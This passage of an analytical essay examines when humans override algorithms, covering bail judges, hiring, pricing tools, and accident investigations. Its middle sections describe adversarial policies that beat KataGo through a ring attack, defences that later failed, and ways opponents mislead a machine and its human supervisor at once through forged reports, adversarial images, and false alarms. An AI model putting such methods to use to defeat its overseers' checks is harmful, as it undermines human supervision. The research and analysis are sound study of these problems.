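The results coaches see may mislead them. When a team goes for it on fourth down and fails, the decision is easy to blame, but a needless punt rarely looks like the reason for a defeat. Roach and Owens found that a failed attempt affects coaches' later decisions in the same game more than a successful one does, much as Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after seeing it err. Coaches have nevertheless become bolder, though the play records don't show how much of that came from the models and how much from copying successful rivals.

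## Records of overrides in courts, hiring and business

Courts and companies that use algorithms, unlike football teams, often record both the recommendation and the final decision, so researchers can count real overrides. They still can't observe what would have happened without the override. If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

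Comparing cases where people followed the algorithm with cases where they overrode it can be misleading, because people may override mainly in difficult cases. Researchers need similar cases that people handled differently. Some courts provide these unintentionally, because their rotas assign similar defendants to both strict and lenient judges. In companies, researchers can compare managers who override often with managers who rarely do, although the two groups may differ in other ways. The most reliable method is a field experiment that randomly assigns who can override the algorithm or who sees its advice.

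### Bail decisions, step by step

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used a court's rota to study 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States. Sixty-two judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The law let them consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk using facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Defendants went free in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention, and stayed in jail in 12% of those where it recommended release.

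A judge may override the algorithm because it seems wrong about a defendant, or because the judge wants to release more or fewer people in general. Wanting a different release rate isn't a prediction error, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 84 of every 100 defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 84 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge jailed some of those 84, so it is unknown whether they would have committed misconduct if released. But other judges were assigned a similar mix of defendants by rota, and some of them released almost everyone with a low score. For low-scoring defendants only, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the points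 and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate if every low-scoring defendant went free was 13.8%, so this judge's overrides raised misconduct by 2.2 percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis at other cutoffs to match every judge's release rate, and accounted for chance variation in each judge's cases. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random, though that share is very uncertain and could be as low as about 40%.

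The random comparison suggests that the defendants judges jailed were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Releasing everyone would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, below the actual 15.9% among the 83% of defendants who went free. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true share could be 20%, but it is still hard to see how judges could choose so badly. Money is probably part of the reason, because the study counts defendants as detained if the judge set bail and they couldn't pay it, so wealth helped to determine who went free. The algorithm never recommended money bail.

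### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants with similar scores and records, so counting overrides would not have identified them. Angelova and colleagues also built a model to imitate each group of judges, using only the facts available to the algorithm, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from facts that the algorithm didn't use.

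Some of those facts were in the report that judges read before the hearing. The worse judges were less willing than the better judges to release defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release defendants for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to other people, which was a better predictor. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Both groups had facts that the formula lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but only the better judges could tell which ones mattered.

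The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate didn't clearly change after such cases.

These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because the researchers couldn't classify individual judges reliably. The average judge released about 500 defendants, so chance could easily move that judge's misconduct rate by three percentage points in either direction. The "better" group consists of every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably includes some who were worse. The only background trait clearly linked to performance was a career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less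 likely to be in the better group. But the researchers tested eight characteristics, and at least one would show a link this strong by chance about a quarter of the time.

Judges' skill persisted from their early cases to their later ones. When a judge's early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point higher relative to the algorithm, the rate in that judge's later cases was about 0.7 points higher. A court could use such records to decide which judges should have wide discretion, but it would need several years of cases for each judge.

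### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The assessment recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial.

Random assignment lets the researchers calculate the change in errors despite the missing outcomes, without knowing the total number of errors in either group. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit. If the judge releases two more of these people per hundred after seeing the assessment, the judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily from two fewer.

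The assessment did not reduce the judge's errors, partly because it changed few decisions, according to the paper's counts.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge overrode it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Release without a deposit | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The judge disagreed with the assessment in 30% of cases without seeing it and overrode it in 24% after seeing it. Most of these overrides would therefore have been disagreements even if the judge had not seen the assessment. The assessment's recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have led to more unnecessary demands for cash.

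The Wisconsin comparison and the bail study in which the algorithm beat 90% of judges seem to conflict because they measured different things. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, which removes any difference in harshness. The Wisconsin comparison includes that difference, since the assessment recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge demanded it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants well but set the threshold for cash bail too high or too low. A judge's overrides may then reduce errors even if the judge is worse at ranking, although the county could get some of the same benefit by changing the threshold.

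The right threshold for requiring cash bail depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were preferable to the risk assessment's recommendations if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, an older language model, the same facts about each defendant. It too was harsher than the judge. The judge never saw its recommendations, so the test is about replacing judges with a language model, not how judges would override one. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that little is known about how judges differ in their responses to them.

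### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers that use job tests often let managers choose an applicant with a lower score. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. The firms cared about length of stay because new staff spent a substantial part of their time in paid training. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often appeared to override the test hired workers who left sooner.

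This comparison is more open to doubt than the bail study because applicants were not randomly assigned to managers. The manager of an unpleasant workplace might hire more low scorers because high scorers turn the job down, and might also lose staff quickly whatever their scores. Comparing similar pools of applicants reduces this problem but can't rule it out. A manager may also have had goals other than a long stay, and might have preferred a fast worker who would leave after a year to a slow one who would stay for two.

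Even if the extra overrides caused the shorter stays, some overrides may have been good decisions. The result compares managers who override often with managers who rarely do, and those who rarely override may have done so only for applicants they knew something important about.

### Who rejects correct advice at work

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury had a clearer measure of success, because an IT problem is either fixed or not. Corporate support workers handled some requests manually and others with a machine-learning tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool.

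In the logs, both the least and the most experienced workers tended to ignore the AI tool's correct advice. The novices apparently couldn't tell which suggestions were good. The veterans were best able to tell, but in interviews they expressed confidence in their own understanding of the systems and felt more accountable for anything that went wrong. If a veteran follows the tool and a server crashes, colleagues will ask why someone so experienced trusted it, whereas ignoring a correct suggestion only delays the fix. Rejecting the advice can therefore make sense for the worker even when it slows the company down.

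### Products on which merchants beat the tool

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool when deciding which products to remove. Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions.

The results behind the average varied by product. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a growing product has a short sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may have heard from local garages that a popular car has started to need a certain repair. For a part that has sold for ten years, the tool has plenty of data and the merchant has little to add. As with the better judges, overrides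 seem to have helped where people had relevant information that the system lacked. The retailer could therefore allow overrides on growing products and restrict them on the rest.

*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (2012) reports that a pricing model raised clearance revenue by about 6% over the old manual process in a field experiment at the fashion chain Zara's Belgian and Irish stores. Zara adopted the model worldwide but let managers reject its prices. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, examined these decisions and found that a lack of trust led managers to stick with the status quo. Of the business studies, this one comes closest to showing people rejecting a decision because it is unfamiliar. The 6% gain compares the model with manual pricing, so it does not show how much the later overrides cost.

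According to UCLA Anderson Review, Zara's managers followed the pricing model more after the company changed the on-screen information to emphasize revenue. The company didn't need to change how the model calculated prices. Fuller explanations had no such effect on air traffic controllers, perhaps because some of them disagreed with their system's aim, whereas Zara's managers already wanted more revenue.

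### Overrides that serve another goal

An override can look like a mistake because the researcher and the person overriding are measuring different things. Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool suggests nightly rates, which hosts can follow or replace. Rental Scale-Up's *No, Airbnb’s Smart Pricing algorithm does not discriminate against black hosts* summarizes a study in which the tool increased hosts' revenue by lowering their rates and filling more nights. Yet according to *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies* (2021), sellers have not received the tool well, and most use inflexible prices.

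Part of this resistance may be a dislike of charging less. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the rent for an imaginary property and then received advice designed to increase their expected revenue. Students advised to lower their price were significantly less likely to accept the advice than those advised to raise it. This happened with both human and AI advisers, and the students were somewhat more willing to follow the AI.

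But more revenue doesn't always leave a host better off. Suppose a host charges $100 a night and fills 15 nights a month, earning $1,500. The tool suggests $85, which would fill 19 nights and bring in $1,615. If each night costs the host $30 in cleaning and time, the four extra nights add $120 in costs and only $115 in revenue. The host is right to refuse, although a study of revenue would count the refusal as an error. Simon Business School notes that a pricing algorithm can't account for what a seller's time is worth to them. Kim (2020) also cautions that the tool may serve Airbnb's interests instead of the host's.

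Angelova and colleagues tested whether other goals could explain the bail judges' poor results. For example, a judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crimes. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Concern for racial fairness didn't explain the results either, since the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. The results were similar within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

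None of those groups identifies a defendant who would lose a job or leave children without a parent if jailed. A judge who released such a person despite a slightly higher risk would break the court's rules, but would not necessarily be predicting badly.

Judges also have their own interests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have feared blame for releasing someone against the algorithm's advice. The same motive could lead judges to use a lenient recommendation as protection from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions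 by 30–40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with the advice changing the consequences of a decision for the judge.

If override rates depend partly on who will take the blame, a human veto may offer little protection when an organisation changes what its system recommends. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines an immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. The tool would presumably have recommended release for some of these people a few weeks earlier, so officers had an obvious reason to object. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

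## Tests in which an opponent exploits the machine or its supervisor

Courts and companies mostly handle cases as they arise, so a system that did well last year, such as a bail algorithm, will probably do about as well this year. In an adversarial setting, someone gains from the decision-maker's errors and looks for situations that produce them, so the cases are no longer typical.

Suppose a machine is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary situations but only 10% of the time in a rare kind of situation that makes up one case in 1,000. Its average accuracy is about 99.8%. If an opponent learns to bring about the rare situation in half of all cases, accuracy drops to about 55%, although the machine has not changed. The drop also makes it easier for a supervisor to help. If the decisions that replace vetoed ones are right half the time, overrides originally raise accuracy only when the supervisor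 is more than 500 times as likely to veto a wrong decision as a right one. After the opponent changes the mix of cases, the supervisor needs to be only about 1.2 times as likely to do so.

The supervisor's catch rate and false veto rate are averages too, and an opponent can also steer towards cases the supervisor judges badly. So an opponent can strengthen or weaken the argument for a veto. The best evidence for a veto comes from Go, and the best argument against one comes from game theory.

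### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the program that researchers used to grade professionals' moves. KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacking programs learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they could also query to predict its replies.

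The first attacker won on a technicality by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But a new attacker trained against the patched program found a more serious weakness.

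In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker lets KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save its stones but fails to detect the danger.

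Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only somewhat.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move, even on expensive home computers.

The attacker itself is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice who helped create it, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Wang's two games are a small test, and the attacker was predicting KataGo's moves rather than his, but other novices also beat it when the researchers let the public play against it online.

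Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat almost anyone.

Beating KataGo through normal play is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site Ifeng, citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that insiders had thought even one win would be a success. Shin faced a later version than Pelrine did, but the difference between receiving two stones and giving away nine is far too large to be explained by skill at ordinary Go.

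Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often did not show that it was losing until one move before the capture. Under Moehring's proposal for radiology, in which the AI decides alone when it is very confident, the AI would have decided most of these positions without a human. Confidence may be a good guide in ordinary cases but fail against an opponent who has searched for mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

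### Defences that worked until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as the starting points for 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when that version searched only 32 steps per move. After the researchers gave the attacker about 50% more training, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 steps per move.

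Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested more thorough defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how newly trained attackers performed against each one.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | KataGo's search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
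| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

In the nine-round defence, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other's latest version. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. But the separately trained attacker then beat the final version, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version. The rings in these attacks differed in size, position and contents. People found the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training against one variant didn't help it much against the next.

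The researchers also checked whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which other strong Go programs shared. They trained a Go program that used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, this program played at just below superhuman strength and was still vulnerable to the original attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that meets only opponents identical to itself may never learn to handle a very different one.

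It is unclear how many separate weaknesses KataGo has. Its developer commented under *Beyond the Board*, the team's post about the defences, that two of the newer attacks are still versions of the ring attack. One persistent weakness would be easier to fix than new ones that keep appearing. However, Tseng and colleagues found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, though it was less effective against deeper search.

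The defences did make attacks require more resources. They also quickly became effective against any attack that stayed the same, so testing against an old attack can be misleading.

The May 2024 version appears to be the latest with a published win rate for an attacker. KataGo's website lists stronger versions from March and April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announces that the analysis service has switched to KataGo's new transformer network, which misreads complicated fights less often. Neither page mentions a test against newly trained attackers. The experiment with the earlier transformer suggests that the new design alone won't remove the weakness, but KataGo's transformer is a different program and was trained differently.

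Ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can still beat the strongest programs this way, by playing messy, deliberately stupid-looking moves, even when the program gets nine extra stones. The article calls the program AlphaGo, which DeepMind retired years ago, so the remark isn't good evidence about any current version. Until someone attacks the 2026 networks and fails, it's fair to assume that the weakness remains.

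### What a veto would have been worth

These games provide the strongest case for a human veto, because a superhuman machine made mistakes that an ordinary player could avoid. Wang and colleagues describe the blunders this way, and Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. But nobody held a veto in any of the games, so its benefit is an inference.

Suppose that KataGo wins all its ordinary games and loses 97.3% of its games against the attacker. A supervisor who can veto its moves saves 60% of the games it would have lost, but turns 5% of the ordinary wins into losses. KataGo's losses to the attacker fall from 97.3% to about 39%. The veto prevents more losses than it causes if attackers make up more than about 8% of KataGo's opponents. If the supervisor spoils only 1% of ordinary wins, the threshold is under 2%. Opponents decide how often the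 attack is used, and anyone playing for high stakes should expect them to use one that works.

The 60% may be optimistic. A supervisor would have to notice the danger several moves before the capture, while the screen showed a 99% chance of winning. A supervisor who knew that KataGo's strange moves are usually good would have another reason not to intervene. Tony Wang had an easier task because he chose his own moves and didn't have to overrule a superhuman program.

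Someone who knew about the weakness could do much better by intervening only when a ring was in danger, which would hardly ever spoil an ordinary game. But someone has to discover the weakness first, and it is harder to spot than Meehl's broken leg. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its weaknesses before they did.

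A second program might do the supervisor's job. It may stop an opponent who has studied only the first program, but it offers much less protection against one who knows a weakness the two share. Freestyle chess players compared several engines, and Hill and Blair want independently built AIs to check each other's military plans. The attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so checking KataGo's moves with either one might have caught its blunder in time. But Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero with the same general method, and other people have used it against several more programs.

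### Plans that sometimes have to look wrong

The case against the veto is strongest when the best plan is deliberately random. Suppose one guard protects two gates. An unguarded gate A is worth 2 to an attacker, an unguarded gate B is worth 1, and a guarded gate is worth nothing. The attacker can learn how often the guard stands at each gate, but not where the guard will be today.

If the guard is at gate A with probability *x*, the expected loss is 2(1 − x) when the attacker chooses A and x when the attacker chooses B. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

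2(1 − x) = x, which gives x = 2/3

| Guard's schedule | Expected loss if A is attacked | Expected loss if B is attacked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always at B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half the time at each | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two-thirds at A, one-third at B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

So on one day in three, good scheduling software sends the guard to the less valuable gate. A supervisor may well see this as a mistake, since gate A is worth twice as much. If the supervisor always moves the guard back to A, the attacker can go to B, and the expected loss rises from 2/3 to 1. Even a supervisor who moves the guard on only 30% of the days when the software chose B raises the expected loss to about 0.77.

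The supervisor may not discover this from experience. An attacker who is also playing optimally attacks A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time. Against this attacker, the guard's position makes no difference to the expected loss, so the overrides appear harmless until the attacker notices them. Against a naive attacker who always tries the more valuable gate, the overrides even help, cutting the expected loss from 2/3 to zero. A supervisor could have years of good results before someone took advantage of the unguarded gate.

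Because no single placement of the guard is correct or wrong in advance, nobody can calculate a false veto rate from individual days. The software's decision is the two-to-one ratio. A supervisor who knows that gate B has become as valuable as gate A should correct the value and let the software choose at random again, now with equal chances. Moving the guard by hand makes sense if the supervisor knows something specific about that day, such as that workers have bricked up gate B.

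The supervisor can learn almost nothing from one surprising day, but can still check whether the software is working by counting the days the guard is at gate A. Over 90 days, the count should be about 60, and chance will rarely move it by more than nine. If the count is only 45, something is probably wrong with the software.

People are poor at producing or recognizing random sequences, so it is risky to let them edit a random schedule. In a 2001 study of professional tennis, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that servers won about equally often whichever side they served to, as game theory predicts. But they switched sides too often for their choices to be random, despite years of practice and a lot of money at stake. A supervisor who won't leave the guard at gate B for three days in a row would make the same mistake. Any three-day stretch has a 1 in 27 chance of being all B, so a year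 should contain about 13 such stretches, counting overlaps.

Security agencies have used this theory for real patrols. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, software that randomizes vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. James Pita, Milind Tambe and the other developers described it in a 2008 paper. Police could adjust or override the schedule to suit local needs, and the software warned them if their changes seemed to make it less random. This seems to me better than either a free veto or none, because the police keep control and can see the harm an override may do.

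Evidence that such schedules prevent attacks is limited because attacks on airports are too rare to compare before and after. The US Coast Guard used a similar system for patrols in the port of Boston from 2011, and the system's developers had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols. This tested the schedule against people trying to beat it but didn't isolate the effect of officers overriding it, so the claim that overrides make patrols easier to exploit still rests mainly on the mathematics.

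The argument doesn't apply when an opponent gets only one chance and can't observe the guard or guess the supervisor's habits, because that opponent can't exploit a predictable override. It also doesn't apply to the many strange machine decisions that have nothing to do with randomness, such as KataGo's decision to abandon its ring.

### Misleading the human and the machine together

Adding a supervisor gives the opponent a new target. Suppose an opponent can create two kinds of situation. In one, the machine is wrong 90% of the time and the supervisor corrects 80% of its errors. In the other, the machine is wrong 30% of the time, but its errors look convincing and the supervisor corrects 10% of them.

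Without a supervisor, the opponent chooses the first situation and causes errors 90% of the time. The supervisor's veto reduces this to 18%, so the opponent switches to the second situation, where 27% of decisions are still wrong. The veto is still very valuable, but a test that used only the first situation would have overstated its benefit, just as tests against the old attacker overstated the strength of KataGo's defences.

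An opponent can create convincing errors with false information. If a forged report reaches both the machine and the supervisor, the machine recommends the wrong action and the supervisor sees the same evidence for it. The supervisor may then be no more likely to veto a wrong decision than a right one, in which case the supervisor's approval is no evidence that the decision is right. Explanations can make this worse, because the machine can accurately cite the forged report as its reason.

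The same image can mislead both a machine and its supervisor, even if they don't share reports. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that fooled several image-recognition models and also influenced people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People are much harder to fool this way when they have more time, so an opponent who can rush the supervisor may be able to use one image to deceive both the supervisor and the machine.

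Deepfakes, realistic videos made or altered by AI, allow a more direct test of joint judgment. In two online studies published in 2022, Matthew Groh and colleagues asked 15,016 participants to tell deepfakes from authentic videos. Ordinary viewers were about as accurate as the leading detection model but made different mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but when the model was wrong, its prediction often made them less accurate.

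The differences between people and the model help supervision because each could correct some of the other's mistakes. When the researchers altered videos in ways that disrupt how people normally perceive faces, people did worse but the model mostly didn't, so people were apparently using an ability that the model lacked. The set of videos was fixed, though, and nobody was adjusting the fakes to fool the person and model together. Deepfakes have also improved greatly since then, so the result is better evidence about how people use a model's verdict than about how well they would detect a fake today.

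An opponent can also attack the machine's reputation rather than its accuracy. Suppose a sensor raises ten alarms a month, eight of them triggered by real intrusions. An opponent then provokes 30 more false alarms a month, so only eight in 40, or 20%, are real. The guards start to ignore the alarm. They are right that most alarms are now false, but the sensor still detects as many intrusions as before. Its owner could show this by staging intrusions and counting how many it detects.

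A false accusation may be enough to damage trust. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could win back some support by dismissing a true report of a scandal as misinformation. This worked against written reports but generally not against video. The experiments concerned news rather than AI advice, but they suggest that trust is easier to damage when people can't inspect the evidence themselves.

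Publicity about a real weakness can have a similar effect. Ke Jie said the discovery had come as a great shock, and asked in the livestream whether AI was really all-powerful. AI isn't all-powerful, and KataGo's failure against the ring attack is a good reason to watch for rings. But it is a poor reason to reject an unfamiliar move elsewhere on the board, and a player who stopped taking KataGo's advice on ordinary openings because of it would play worse.

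### When a veto can withstand an opponent

To use a veto well, a supervisor needs either a different way of judging the machine's information or a separate source of information. A person supervising KataGo sees the same stones as the program but could still help, because the information is sound and people judge rings of stones differently. If the opponent has forged the information, judging it differently isn't enough, and the supervisor needs another source, such as a second sensor, a witness or a phone call to someone the opponent hasn't reached.

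The supervisor also needs time to use that source. Crews with only seconds to decide, such as those of the Patriot batteries and the USS *Vincennes*, may have the authority to refuse but no time to check. An opponent can also use up that time by forcing many decisions at once. If a proper check catches 60% of errors, but the supervisor can check only ten of every 100 decisions, chosen at random, the supervisor will catch 6% of all errors on average.

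Finally, a human has to be able to see the failure in time to act. Anyone who knows what to look for can see a threatened ring. Posting a guard at the less valuable gate isn't a failure, and a faulty schedule becomes visible only over many days.

If a supervisor who can't check every decision checks only the ones that look strange, an opponent will try to cause errors that look ordinary. The supervisor should therefore also check some ordinary-looking decisions, chosen at random so that the opponent can't predict which ones will go unchecked.

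## Accident investigations

Ships and aircraft often record what their equipment displayed, so investigators can compare those records with what people believed. Investigators can also establish who had the authority to decide and how much time that person had to do so. Their findings show how an override went wrong in much more detail than court or company records do, and can also show that a well-known case was not an override.

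### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

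The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) doesn't support describing the downing as a human override of a machine decision. Aegis tracked aircraft but did not determine their type, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called "still a matter for human judgment" in an endorsement. An operator had labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" soon after take-off. Captain Will Rogers, who had the authority to fire, therefore had no identification by Aegis to override.

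Aegis did have accurate data, and the crew's beliefs differed from it.

| | Crew's report after the shooting | Aegis recording at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Code used by Iranian F-14 fighters | Code consistent with an airliner |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

The *Vincennes* crew's mistaken identification of an airliner as an F-14 began with a real signal. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a ship's radio query with a code, and an operator read these codes on a separate panel. The panel picked up replies from a distance that the operator set by hand, and the setting did not change as the aircraft moved. For almost 90 seconds it stayed near Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, while the airliner flew away. The operator probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground and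 announced an F-14. The crew trusted this reading too much and later neglected others that contradicted it.

In the half-minute before the captain's decision, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information to what they expect. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also considered a simpler explanation, that the crew member may have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and others may have mistaken it for altitude.

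Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a third account, in which Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reused 4474 for a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone answered, correctly for the Navy jet, that it was descending at 450 knots. An airport's history page is a weak source, but the official timeline supports part of this account. About two minutes before the missile launch, an operator looked up 4474 and found an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that doesn't exclude confusion over 4474. If this account is right, the way Aegis assigned track numbers helped mislead the crew.

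The correct altitude was easy to find, but the captain, Rogers, did not have it in front of him because the large screens did not display it. The officer advising him on air threats could have read it on a nearby console but didn't look, and later testified, "I reacted to people". Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes. The regional commander agreed to the attack if the ship gave a warning first, but had no live data to check the *Vincennes*'s reports against, so this second approval added no independent evidence.

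Even with the recordings, senior officers disagreed about whether Rogers would still have fired if he had received different information. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. General George Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings.

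### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases, people acted on a wrong machine classification, which is an error of commission.

The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's transponder was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications links that would have given it more information about nearby air traffic. The battery's crew had authority to fire in self-defence and about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as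 its flight path changed.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre reports in *Army of None* that the crew had been ordered only to ready the launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. If so, the launch needed no human approval, and anyone who wanted to veto it had to do so beforehand.

False alarms were a serious danger because real targets were so rare. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic-missile attacks. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile alarms would have been false, and crews would have had reason to doubt them even though the software was very accurate.

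Drawing on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working on air defence, Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are badly suited to watching an automatic system for long periods and then intervening within seconds. More training can help, but operators may still have only a minute to decide.

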